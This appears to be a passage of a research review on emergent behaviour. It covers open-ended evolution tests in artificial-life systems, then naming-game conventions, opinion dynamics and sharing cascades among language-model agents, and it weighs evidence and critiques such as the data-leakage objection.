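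In a later model, parasites competed to match the bit patterns of fixed hosts. Maley judged that this one did reach unbounded adaptive activity, but found the success "underwhelming" and took it as a sign that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measure. Channon disputes that the model passed, because it showed less new activity than its shadow and Maley had examined only its early growth. Maley conceded the first point but expected the curves to cross later. Maley also thought early growth was the right thing to examine, since life on Earth may still be in that phase.

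*A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) describes a more systematic attempt to pass the revised test, made by Stout and Spector in 2005. They tried populations that changed only by random drift, populations evolving towards a fixed goal, and populations whose goal changed at regular intervals, first simply and then in more complex ways. None reached class 3. Stout and Spector saw a trade-off between innovation and persistence, since sustaining both would take a goal that continually required new solutions without making the old ones useless. They attributed much of the test's robustness to the component-by-component subtraction.

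They failed to break the test, which is decent evidence that a system can't pass by drift or by chasing a simple moving target. But this evidence covers only the tricks they tried, and people who want a system to pass may be more patient than people trying to break the test.

### Cheaper comparisons

Resetting adds work to a control that is already laborious. Someone has to find every point in the program where selection acts and replace it with a random choice. The generic neutral model of Rechtsteiner and Bedau avoids this. Its individuals have a fixed number of genes, each with a fixed number of variants. At every time step the program picks *r* individuals at random to have one child each, mutates some of the children's genes, and removes *r* individuals at random to make room.

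In a second paper, *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity* (1999), Rechtsteiner and Bedau ran the generic model alongside two versions of the simulated bugs at a range of mutation rates. In every neutral population, generic or tailor-made, the average age of genotypes was roughly proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the chance that a newborn carries a mutation. When mutation is rare, a genotype stays until a new one arises and replaces it, so halving the mutation rate doubles the wait. Among the simulated bugs themselves, age fell faster as mutation increased, roughly as 1/*m*^2.2 in one version and 1/*m*^1.4 in the other. A component's long life is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often new components arise.

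The generic model suits systems with a steady population and genomes of fixed length, and Geb has neither. The model also does nothing about drift, since it never closely resembles the real population.

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019), in *The MODES Toolbox*, drop the shadow altogether, although they allow others to keep it. Their filter marks every individual alive at some moment, waits *t* generations, and keeps only the genomes that still have living descendants. To settle what to count, they disable each position in a genome in turn and discard the positions that make no difference to fitness. Two genomes that differ only in useless stretches then count as one, which would have helped in Echo. From what remains they compute four measures:

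- change, the number of surviving genomes that were not among the survivors last time;
- novelty, the number that have never been among them before;
- complexity, the largest number of useful positions in any one genome;
- ecology, how varied and evenly spread the surviving genomes are.

Measuring change separately from novelty proved useful in one test on 20-bit genomes, in which Dolson and colleagues penalised individuals for being too similar. The population kept changing but produced no more novelty than the baseline, presumably because it was cycling through genomes it had already found.

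The same tests exposed the weakness of the filter. The only treatment that still reliably produced novelty at the end was a high mutation rate, and Dolson and colleagues explain that drift kept new lineages alive for longer than *t*. They had set *t* to *N*, but a population of *N* individuals without selection typically takes 2*N* generations to descend entirely from a single ancestor. A shadow is meant to subtract this kind of random survival. Dolson and colleagues regard letting some drift through as mostly an advantage, because drift is part of evolution. Channon replies that persistence alone is no substitute for adaptive persistence, and Channon is right if the question is whether selection caused a pattern. Dolson and colleagues also say that their measures cannot distinguish bounded activity from the kind found in Geb.

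### What a pass leaves open

The median is safer than the mean, but Dolson and colleagues point out that it can mislead in a similar way. If selection keeps 51 percent of the components unchanged, the median rises forever, whatever the other 49 percent do.

This could be a problem in Geb, because Channon noticed that different rules can have the same effect on an agent, and that such synonyms became more common as the rules grew longer. Suppose half of a system's components never change, while synonyms keep replacing the rest. The unchanged half would push up the median. Each synonym would outlast its copy in the shadow, because what it does is useful, and would eventually count as new. The system could then be classed as unbounded even though nothing in it had done anything new since the start. Nobody has shown that Geb works like this, and the spinners and rebels were real innovations.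 But they appeared early, and there is little evidence besides the counts that innovation continued over the millions of steps that followed.

Subtracting the shadow's activity can greatly change the test's result, as a recent application shows. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) simulated a world of agents that eat one another, in twenty runs of two million steps each. They counted each value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a component. Before subtraction, total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in eight. After subtraction, it was bounded in all twenty, and new activity was almost always zero.

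The normalised totals fell below zero. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection left more distinct values in the shadow. This could explain the negative totals only for values that come and go, because a component counts as zero while it is absent from the real run. De Pinho and Sinapayen also judged by eye whether each curve was bounded. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit, though this too extrapolates from a finite run.

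Other critics have returned to the emergence problem. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, call the choice of components arbitrary and add that a component can take on a new function without its counter recording the change. They also say that some of the MODES measures make sense only in Avida, a world of self-copying programs. That seems too harsh, given the tests on 20-bit genomes. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites a more radical argument by Stepney and Hickinbotham, that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined beforehand. If so, a failed test proves little, because the interesting changes may have happened outside what the test measures, but the argument does less to undermine a pass.

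Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, describe a study of patents that got around the problem. Bedau and others used a learning algorithm to find clusters of related inventions as the data came in, so they did not have to know the components at the start. Packard and colleagues also discuss a simple model by Hintze that keeps producing new entities that are all different but statistically very similar. They conclude that there are several kinds of open-endedness and that no single test can cover them all.

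By 2024 Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the revised test. Channon's current procedure adds a check on complexity, measured by how many different components an agent uses. In Geb this number keeps rising with the limits on population and network size, but only logarithmically. Extrapolating to a world with room for 6.4 quadrillion agents, Channon gets a maximum of about 53 active genes per agent, compared with roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in a nematode worm. Channon also advises researchers to look at what has evolved as well as count it, because looking could reveal a flaw in the test. For future systems, Channon wants behaviour that people can follow.

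## The naming game: do agents form conventions or recall them?

The naming game produces behaviour that people can follow, as Channon wanted. Players meet in pairs, each says a name, and both are rewarded if the names match. Nobody sees the whole group, yet people who play the game in laboratories end up sharing one name. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, report that language-model agents do the same. Critics replied that the models may only have been repeating material about such games from their training data.

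In the standard experiment, 24 agents run on the same model. At each step the program draws two at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; if not, both lose 50. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points and shows its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the scores. It describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and does not mention a population, although the partner keeps changing. The program shuffles the list for every agent at every turn, so agents cannot agree simply by taking the first letter.

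Ashery and colleagues used four models: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from Meta, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet from Anthropic.

### Agreement, bias and minorities

Populations of every model came to agree on one letter. All but the Llama-2 populations did so by population round 15 (a population round is as many pairings as there are agents). Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters. The 26-letter result is weak evidence that agents form conventions, because they overwhelmingly picked A before interacting. The main experiment avoids this common cause of agreement by leaving A out.

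The other two findings come from a simpler version with only two letters, Q and M. Ashery and colleagues asked thousands of agents with empty memories to choose one, then ran 40 populations of each model. They also added committed agents, which always say the other letter, to populations that had already agreed on one. The last two columns give the smallest number of committed agents that got everyone else to switch.

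| Model | First choices for M | Populations agreeing on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5 | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split, but the Llama populations nearly always ended up with M. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The evidence for it in Claude is weak, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time. Claude populations also gave up one letter as easily as the other.

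The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, so it was not always a minority. Llama-3.1 populations that started in complete agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues recorded how a Llama-3.1 agent responds to each possible history. An agent that matched in its first meeting repeats its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and one that failed switches 97.3 percent of the time, whichever letter it used. The bias appears at the third meeting. An agent that matched on M and then failed against a partner who said Q keeps M 15.9 percent of the time, but with the letters exchanged, it keeps Q only 6.4 percent of the time. Averaged over the eight likeliest histories, the chance of choosing M at the third meeting is 56.3 percent. Each extra M gives some later partner another reason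 to say M, so M's lead grows.

"Unbiased" therefore means that an agent has no preference before it has any history. The preference for M already exists in the single model, which responds unevenly to certain histories, and a researcher could find it by showing one agent a made-up history. But a population is needed to generate those histories and compound the effect.

### Two objections and a reply

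Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, first object to a rule in the code. In the classic naming game, two agents that match on a name delete every other name from their lists. This "pruning" makes another match on that name more likely, so Barrie and Törnberg consider it trivial that the agents keep choosing it.

Barrie and Törnberg seem to have based their objection on the wrong program. They cite a line in NG_module.py, but the notes to *AI-norms*, Barrie's copy of the code, list that file among the scripts for simulating the theoretical game, which involves no language model. The language-model agents keep both their failures and their successes in memory, as the histories above show. Strangely, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) do not point this out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent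 to data leakage"*. They defend pruning as a standard part of the game and add that it treats all names alike, so it could not explain a bias towards one of them.

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection is data leakage. To test for it, they showed fourteen models the rules from the original prompt, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the final agreement. GPT-4.1, for example, answered that rational players would "lock in" to their first success, but it did not identify the game as the naming game.

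These questions are somewhat leading. Asking a model for a theory encourages it to produce one, and "how will it converge" implies that it will. The fourteen models also did not include Llama-2 or Llama-3.1. Still, the basic finding is easy to believe, because coordination games are standard in introductions to game theory.

Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that models may recognise the game, but deny that this explains the results. They make four main points:

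- The models described a game between two players. Flint Ashery and colleagues asked them five times each whether they were facing one player or a population, and every answer was one player.
- Locking in after a first success would hinder global agreement, because different pairs succeed with different names.
- Committed minorities overturned conventions, which should not happen if agents were following a script that ends in stable agreement.
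- Llama-3.1 populations gave up an established convention unaided.

### Agreement without any knowledge

Agents with no prior knowledge can also agree on a name. In the classic naming game, each agent is just a list of names, which starts empty. Agents interact in pairs, with one speaking and the other listening. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it to its list. Here is a possible run with four agents.

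| Step | Speaker → listener | Name | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | F (invented) | F | F | – | – |
| 2 | C → D | J (invented) | F | F | J | J |
| 3 | A → C | F | F | F | J, F | J |
| 4 | D → B | J | F | F, J | J, F | J |
| 5 | C → B | F | F | F | F | J |
| 6 | A → D | F | F | F | F | J, F |
| 7 | D → B | F | F | F | F | F |

At step 5, C could just as well have said J. Then B and C would both have kept only J, three of the four agents would have had J alone, and J would probably have won. No agent in this population has read about coordination games, and the rules don't favour F. So agreement is weak evidence for anything special about language models, and data leakage isn't needed to explain it. Ashery and colleagues plot the classic model beside their results and find that it captures the course of agreement well.

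Not every simple rule leads to agreement. Suppose agents choose between Q and M, repeat their letter after a match, and switch to their partner's letter after a mismatch. When a Q player meets an M player, the two swap letters, so the number of Q players never changes and a divided population stays divided. Llama-3.1 agents do nearly this after their first meeting. They can reach agreement only because, with a longer memory, they sometimes keep their letter after a mismatch. This supports the reply's second point, that the advice models give when asked, to repeat what worked, is not enough to produce global agreement.

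Agents can also agree without negotiating. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve smaller models and showed every agent the same list of names in the same order. Ten of the models formed conventions, six of them in 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could detect one. In the five cases with a full record, the agents matched in each of the first twenty meetings, always on the first name in the list.

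When each agent received a separately shuffled list, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to converge, and they still settled on the same name as before. They were therefore relying partly on the order of the list and partly on a shared preference for one name. The classic game took a median of 2,076 interactions under the same conditions. Such fast convergence is a warning sign, because agents that start with the same preference have less to agree on.

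Ashery and colleagues guarded against both problems. They shuffled the lists and found that Llama-2 and Claude agents had no significant preference among the ten letters before their first meeting. Those agents are very unlikely to have agreed without influencing one another.

### What survives

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if local interactions produce it without a central authority. Barrie and Törnberg ask whether the models are doing anything that their training data did not already contain. Both could be right, because each agent might follow a rule that its model learned from textbooks while the interactions among agents determine which letter becomes the convention.

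Collective bias is the hardest result to explain away, because there is no textbook rule for choosing M over Q and a pruning rule would treat them alike. Ashery and colleagues also found the effect with random six-character strings, with reworded prompts and in a version of Llama-3.1 that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The bias is still partly a model prior, but it appears only when the model responds to a history of earlier rounds.

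The success of minorities is weaker evidence than the reply suggests. GPT-4.1 advised repeating a choice after a success, and committed agents cause failures. A player who understood coordination games perfectly would also switch after meeting enough partners who said something else. Their success does rule out a cruder kind of recall, in which agents reproduce the published result. In the best-known human experiment, the tipping point was about 25 percent, and only Claude came near it. Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point for seven models, and none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 percent.

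Llama-3.1's unaided switch from Q to M is harder to reconcile with recall, because agents that had seen only successful matches on Q should have kept using it. But the switch also shows how strong the model's own bias towards M was, because the first agent to say M had been given no reason to by the other agents.

The weakest evidence is that models described a two-player game. The prompt says there are two players, so the description shows only that the models read the prompt. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that a model drawing on the literature would have mentioned populations, but many textbook coordination games have two players.

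Even if a model recognises a game, that recognition may not have caused its choices. Bin Tareaf asked the twelve models, outside the games, whether they knew the experiments, and found that recognition predicted none of the behaviour. Twelve models are too few to exclude a modest effect, but the result is evidence against recognition being the main cause.

Better evidence comes from changing something the agents cannot see. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in eight networks, with each agent connected to three neighbours. The prompt was the same in every network, and in 2,000 trials with empty memories the model showed no preference among the ten letters. Yet more competing letters consistently stayed in use in the more centralised networks. The model's knowledge of coordination games was the same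 in every network, so it cannot explain that difference.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that the agents' choices are described well by a simple rule called fictitious play, in which an agent picks whatever its recent partners have said most often. A model could have learned this rule from accounts of coordination games or from other texts in which people adapt to one another, or it could be continuing the pattern in its prompt. The choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

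The prompt explains more of the result than either side acknowledges. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, point out that the experimenters told the agents to maximise points and gave points for matching, and that such payoffs were already known to produce conventions. The experiment shows that these agents can sustain a convention when matching earns points, but not whether they would form one without that incentive.

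### Experiments that could separate the accounts

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen. Disguising a familiar game is not enough. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* describes a test with disguised versions of familiar games, including noughts and crosses presented as a number puzzle. The models often named the original game from its rules alone. Using new words does not solve the problem either. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents invented words for five unfamiliar objects and, after many early failures, agreed on one word for each. The agents could still have remembered the game, even though they cannot have remembered the words.

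Changing the payoffs is more promising, because the familiar result is then no longer the profitable one. Bin Tareaf ran a version of the naming game that rewards mismatches, and reports that convention formation "is not reversed when the payoffs reward mismatching". Taken at face value, this means agents kept agreeing even when agreement lost them points. That looks like habit or recall, and it is the best evidence so far for the critics. But the models were small, and some of them agreed from the first meeting anyway. The same test would be more informative with models that start out neutral.

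Researchers could also train two models on the same text, but remove everything about coordination games or conventions from one training set. If populations of both models behaved alike, data leakage would not be needed to explain the behaviour. This would be expensive, and the filtering would be difficult because ordinary stories are full of people adopting one another's habits.

A less demanding approach is to look inside an existing model. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a technique that translates activity in a model's inner layers into words. While the model played a repeated game, words such as "strategy" and "behavior" kept appearing, which suggests that it recognized an economic game. This doesn't show that recognition affects the model's choices. To test that, a researcher would have to suppress the corresponding activity during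 a naming game and check whether the agent's choices change while it can still follow the rules.

### What group size changes

The 2026 follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varies the number of other agents, which is another thing agents cannot see. Flint, Aiello and colleagues used four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B from the Qwen family, and Llama-3.1-70B) and eleven pairs of words with social overtones, such as "her" and "his". Flint was also the lead author of the earlier experiment but uses a shorter name here.

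Running thousands of language-model agents would cost too much, so Flint and colleagues simulated them using a table of the model's choice probabilities. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different histories. They put every one of these histories in a prompt and recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. A simulated agent looks up its current history, chooses a word with the recorded probability, adds the new interaction to its memory and drops the oldest. The simulations closely matched direct runs of the models.

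In groups of 24, interaction amplified the agents' initial preference, reversed it, or created one where there had been none. Llama-3.1 showed a reversal: it initially preferred "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical initial preferences, yet populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". The classic naming game produces only amplification when its agents have a fixed preference.

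As groups grow, the outcome becomes more predictable. GPT-4o shows no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the share of groups that agree on "African" rises from 59.9 percent with 3 agents to 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100 and essentially all with 1,000. A few chance early matches can make either word win in a small group, but in a large group they cancel out and the small bias in the response table determines the winner. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 56 percent of the time, heads wins a best of three about 59 percent of the time but a best of 1,001 almost always.

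The size at which the outcome becomes certain varies from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". For very large groups, Flint and colleagues replace the simulation with an equation. If *x_k* is the share of agents with history *k*, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_k+\sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

where *P_k(i, j)* is the probability that an agent with history *i* has history *k* after meeting an agent with history *j*. The first term counts agents leaving history *k* and the second counts those arriving. Complete agreement on either word is a point at which nothing changes any more. For most pairs of words, agreement on the less favoured word is either unstable, so that the slightest disturbance ends it, or stable but out of reach for a population that starts with empty memories. Llama with "less" and "more" is an exception. Neither agreement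 is stable, and large groups stay mixed.

This makes it hard to maintain that the results are "observationally equivalent" to data leakage. The response table and the model's training data are the same for 3 agents as for 1,000. Only the number of agents differs, yet the outcome changes. Recall could have shaped the table's entries, but it cannot explain why the outcome depends on group size.

The study also weakens the original claim. A convention is supposed to be arbitrary, so another group in the same situation might have settled on a different one. Anagnou and Salge argue that this is no longer true above the threshold size, and that the result should then no longer count as a norm. A large population very reliably settles on the word that the model's responses favour.

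When the first paper appeared, Ashery said in City St George's announcement, *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, that what the agents do together "can't be reduced to what they do alone". This is true if "alone" means an agent's choice before it has met any others. But the later study derives the group's behaviour from single agents' responses to all 1,365 histories and the rule for who meets whom. For small groups, this derivation takes a step-by-step simulation, as Bedau's weak emergence requires, and gives only the odds for each word.

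## Opinion consensus: averaging or returning to the model's prior?

Agents in the naming game have no reason to prefer one letter over another, but a language model already has an answer to many questions of opinion before it meets another agent. A group that ends in agreement may have averaged its members' views, or each member may have returned to that answer on its own. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in an early experiment in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. They gave ten ChatGPT agents different characters and opinions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a separate model scored the reaction.

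The groups started at an average of 0 and moved towards the truth. They ended at an average of −1.33 when discussing a false statement, such as that global warming is a government conspiracy, and +0.52 when discussing a true one. Even a group of ten firm believers in the conspiracy ended at −1.3.

However, all 15 topics had a known right answer, and agents that gave their opinion ten times without ever interacting drifted in a similar way. Chuang and colleagues therefore attributed the result to the model's inherent bias towards accurate information. Later citations can omit this explanation. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), for example, lists the finding among results on interacting agents, describing networks that "reach consensus in line with scientific reality".

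The two averages differ in size, which suggests that the agents also tend to disagree with whatever statement they are given. A pull of about 0.9 towards the truth and one of about 0.4 towards disagreement would produce both averages. Ten agents that began by denying that global warming is real ended at −1.2, still denying it.

### Coupling gain

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, tried to measure directly how much other agents influence an agent's opinion, using opinions from 0 to 100. The coupling gain, γ, is how far an agent's stated opinion moves when a neighbour's stated opinion changes by one unit. Yang asked an agent the same question several times, changed only the neighbour's opinion, and fitted a straight line to the answers. If the neighbour goes from 40 to 60 and the agent's answer goes from 50 to 54, the gain is 0.2. The gain is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour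 and 1 if it moves as far as the neighbour does.

The gain was 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max and 0.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

Presenting the value as an impersonal number rather than a neighbour's also made little difference. DeepSeek's gain was 0.50 for the impersonal number and 0.47 for the neighbour's, and Claude's was 0.09 and 0.11. Yang gives figures for only these two models. The paper concludes that the gain measures a response to evidence, but it could also reflect anchoring, a tendency to stay close to any number that has just appeared.

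In either case, the gain is not evidence of trust or a wish to conform. It can still carry real influence through a population, because the numbers there come from other agents. But a claim that agents conform to each other needs a control that presents the same content without attributing it to anyone.

### Starting groups in different places

Yang distinguishes averaging from a return to the prior by starting groups at different mean opinions and plotting each group's final mean against its initial mean. If the agents average, a group that starts 10 points higher ends 10 points higher, so the slope is close to 1. If they return to the model's prior, all groups end at the same mean and the slope is close to 0.

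The formula behind this test assumes that each agent's next opinion is a weighted average. Its neighbours' current opinions get weight γ, the model's prior *p* gets weight η, and the agent's own initial opinion gets the rest:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\gamma\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^t+(1-\gamma-\eta)\,x_i^0+\eta\,p$$

Here *W_ij* is the share of agent *i*'s attention that goes to agent *j*. If every agent also receives the same total attention, averaging over neighbours leaves the group's mean unchanged. Taking the mean of both sides then gives

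$$m_{t+1}=\gamma\,m_t+(1-\gamma-\eta)\,m_0+\eta\,p$$

Once the mean stops changing, *m* has the same value *m\** on both sides, and solving for it gives

$$m^*=(1-\kappa)\,m_0+\kappa\,p,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

So κ is the prior's share of the weight that does not go to neighbours. The slope is 1 − κ. The group's shift from its starting mean, which Yang calls the bias, is κ(*p* − *m₀*).

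If γ is 0.4, η is 0.3 and the prior is 0, then κ is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A group that starts at 80 moves to 56, 46.4 and 42.6 in the first three rounds and settles at 40. A group that starts at 20 settles at 10. The gap between the groups shrinks from 60 points to 30, which is a slope of 0.5.

A slope of 1 indicates averaging only if the opinions within the group also move closer together, because agents that never change their opinions would produce the same slope. Opinions did move closer together in some of Yang's numerical groups. When every agent could see every other, Claude agents ended with a spread of 0.2 points and DeepSeek agents with a spread of 3.6.

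The initial opinion in the formula is also a problem. When Yang checked, Claude and GPT agents stayed close to their latest opinion, and their initial opinion had almost no further effect. In that case, even a weak prior eventually determines the agents' opinions. If opinions move 5 percent of the remaining distance toward the prior in each round, the slope is 0.81 after 4 rounds but 0.08 after 50. A slope near 1 in a short experiment may therefore only mean that there were too few rounds for the prior's effect to show.

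### Debatable claims and settled facts

Yang ran the test on four models and six claims. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, every model's groups ended within 1.5 points of where they began. The small shifts alone would be weak evidence of averaging, since a group that started near the middle of the scale would also stay there if the model's prior were near the middle, but the slopes were also close to 1.

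The models behaved differently on settled facts. The table gives the average shift for two false claims and the slope for three percentages. The percentage tests also included Qwen.

| Model | Shift: vaccines are harmful | Shift: the Earth is flat | Slope: water on Earth (71%) | Slope: water in the body (60%) | Slope: oxygen in air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −28.3 | −46.2 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
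| GPT-5.5 | −26.6 | −46.1 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | −6.5 | −18.4 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini | −0.4 | −0.2 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | – | – | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On the flat Earth question, Claude groups ended close to 2, which is also what a Claude agent answers when asked alone. Gemini groups stayed near their starting mean even on that question.

The percentage questions address a possible flaw in the other two tests. The prior on a flat Earth is at the bottom of the scale, so anything that pushed opinions downwards would gather them at 0 from any starting point, and this would look like a return to a prior even if the model had no particular answer to return to. On the water question, however, Qwen groups that started at 15 rose to about 71 and groups that started at 90 fell to about the same value, which a push towards one end of the scale cannot explain.

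There were few repeats, mostly five for each claim and three for each percentage. GPT's slope of 0.72 has a standard deviation of 0.36, so it is weak evidence of which process occurred.

Yang presents these results as a correction to Chuang and colleagues, claiming that they did not separate genuine averaging from the effect of a prior. This is a little unfair, because Chuang and colleagues tested no debatable claims and had identified the bias themselves. Yang also used newer models and a numerical scale instead of rerunning the ChatGPT groups. The new results do show that the move towards accurate views depends on the model and the question.

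Other experiments cast some doubt on averaging for debatable claims. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) had networks of 30 agents write posts about climate change, vaccines and gun control, then fitted several equations to the opinions in the posts. Adding a term that pulls towards one opinion for each model and topic reduced the error in the predicted group mean by up to 88 percent. Equations that left out neighbours' opinions often fitted well, and the initial opinion never had a weight above 0.04, even on gun control, where Yang's results suggest averaging. The models were smaller, though, and the extra term could partly reflect the program that scored the posts.

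In two-agent conversations on twelve topics, the model's default view again explained more of the change in opinions than any other factor (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025, *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*). Interaction mattered relatively more for GPT-4o-mini and Grok, the more capable of the six models tested. But those two also changed their opinions least, so the relative effect of interaction may have been larger only because their biases were small.

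Sometimes a group ends up outside the range of its starting opinions, which averaging cannot produce. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents discuss a medical diagnosis, and confidence in the right answer often rose above any agent's initial level. They explain this with a hidden "anchor", an internal belief that keeps pulling each agent back towards it. Anchors fitted to some runs helped to predict another run for Llama, but they gave no average advantage for Qwen and made predictions much worse for gpt-oss.

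Exchanging evidence could also move a group's opinions outside their initial range. If two diagnoses are equally likely at first, and two agents each have independent evidence that makes them 70 percent sure of the same one, they should be about 84 percent sure after combining their evidence. Agents running on the same model seldom have independent evidence, but because they could, leaving the initial range does not prove that there is an anchor.

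### One neighbour or several

When Yang had groups of six agents discuss in ordinary text, the Claude and GPT groups came closest to agreement. These models have the two lowest coupling gains, although a higher gain might be expected to make agreement easier. Their groups ended with spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed 59 to 76 points apart.

A one-neighbour measurement differs from these discussions in format and in the number of neighbours. When the neighbour gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Five numerical neighbours moved Claude by 0.42 for each unit, compared with 0.15 for one.

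One written argument moved DeepSeek by 0.27, but a group of agents writing text moved it by only about 0.01. A researcher therefore cannot predict a group's influence by simply adding up the influence of single neighbours. If those influences were added or averaged, a group that agreed should move the model at least as much as one of its members would. Yang suggests that agents may respond to how far the neighbours agree among themselves. Across 15 models, those with a higher one-neighbour gain tended to respond less to a group, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The difference in format could also be responsible, since the gain was measured with numbers and the group response with text.

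Measuring the response in a matching group worked much better. Yang recorded how far an agent moved towards a group that wrote in ordinary text, then used this pull to forecast which of the five models' groups would converge. All five forecasts were right. Across 16 models, a stronger pull went with a smaller final spread (r = −0.70), accounting for about half of the variation in spread. Mixtral-8x22B was an exception, since its pull was strong but its group stayed divided. The forecast is short-range, using one step of a discussion to predict the result of several, but the split between models whose groups converged and those whose groups did not also held in sparser networks and in groups of ten.

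Some lasting disagreement came from the prompt. When Chuang and colleagues told agents to believe only information that supported their views, the final spread of opinions on false statements rose from 0.60 to 1.24. When Yang set up two opposed communities, ordinary agents closed about half the gap between them, while agents with a similar instruction did not close it at all.

### Predicting a thousand agents from one

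Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, took matched measurement further. They put 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, in a social network and had a few of them share a political post. Whenever more of an agent's contacts had shared the post, the program told the agent how many of the accounts it followed supported the post and asked whether it would share the post too. Agents had no memory of earlier decisions and could not take back a share. Baumann and Starnini ran the experiment with four posts on three kinds of network.

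They predicted the outcome from the answers of single agents. For each post, they asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of *k*, the number of contacts, and *m*, the number who had shared. The proportion of yes answers is *f*(*m*, *k*). An agent gets a new chance to share with each additional sharer, so the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is

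$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\big(1-f(m',k)\big)$$

For example, if an agent says yes with probability 0.2 after one contact has shared and 0.5 after two, *F* is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. An existing theory of cascades gives the final number of sharers from *F* and the distribution of contacts.

An agent's chance of sharing a post depends on how many contacts it has, as well as on the fraction who have shared the post. Agents almost never shared when 2 of their 10 contacts had, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. The post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, agents shared a post about the right to own a gun 82 percent of the time, and each of the other posts at most 23 percent of the time.

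Baumann and Starnini also tried an average response that ignored the number of contacts. Its predictions differed from the full table's by 14 percent of the population on average, and by 36 percent in the worst case, which was a network with a few very well-connected agents. A response measured in one large group usually did worse. Every post took off from the smallest set of initial sharers when this response was applied by fraction, and posts hardly spread when it was applied by number.

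With the full table, the predictions closely followed the language-model runs, including the proportion of initial sharers needed for a post to spread widely. The main exception was a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly too early. On two of the three networks, its results were closer to the average response than to the full one.

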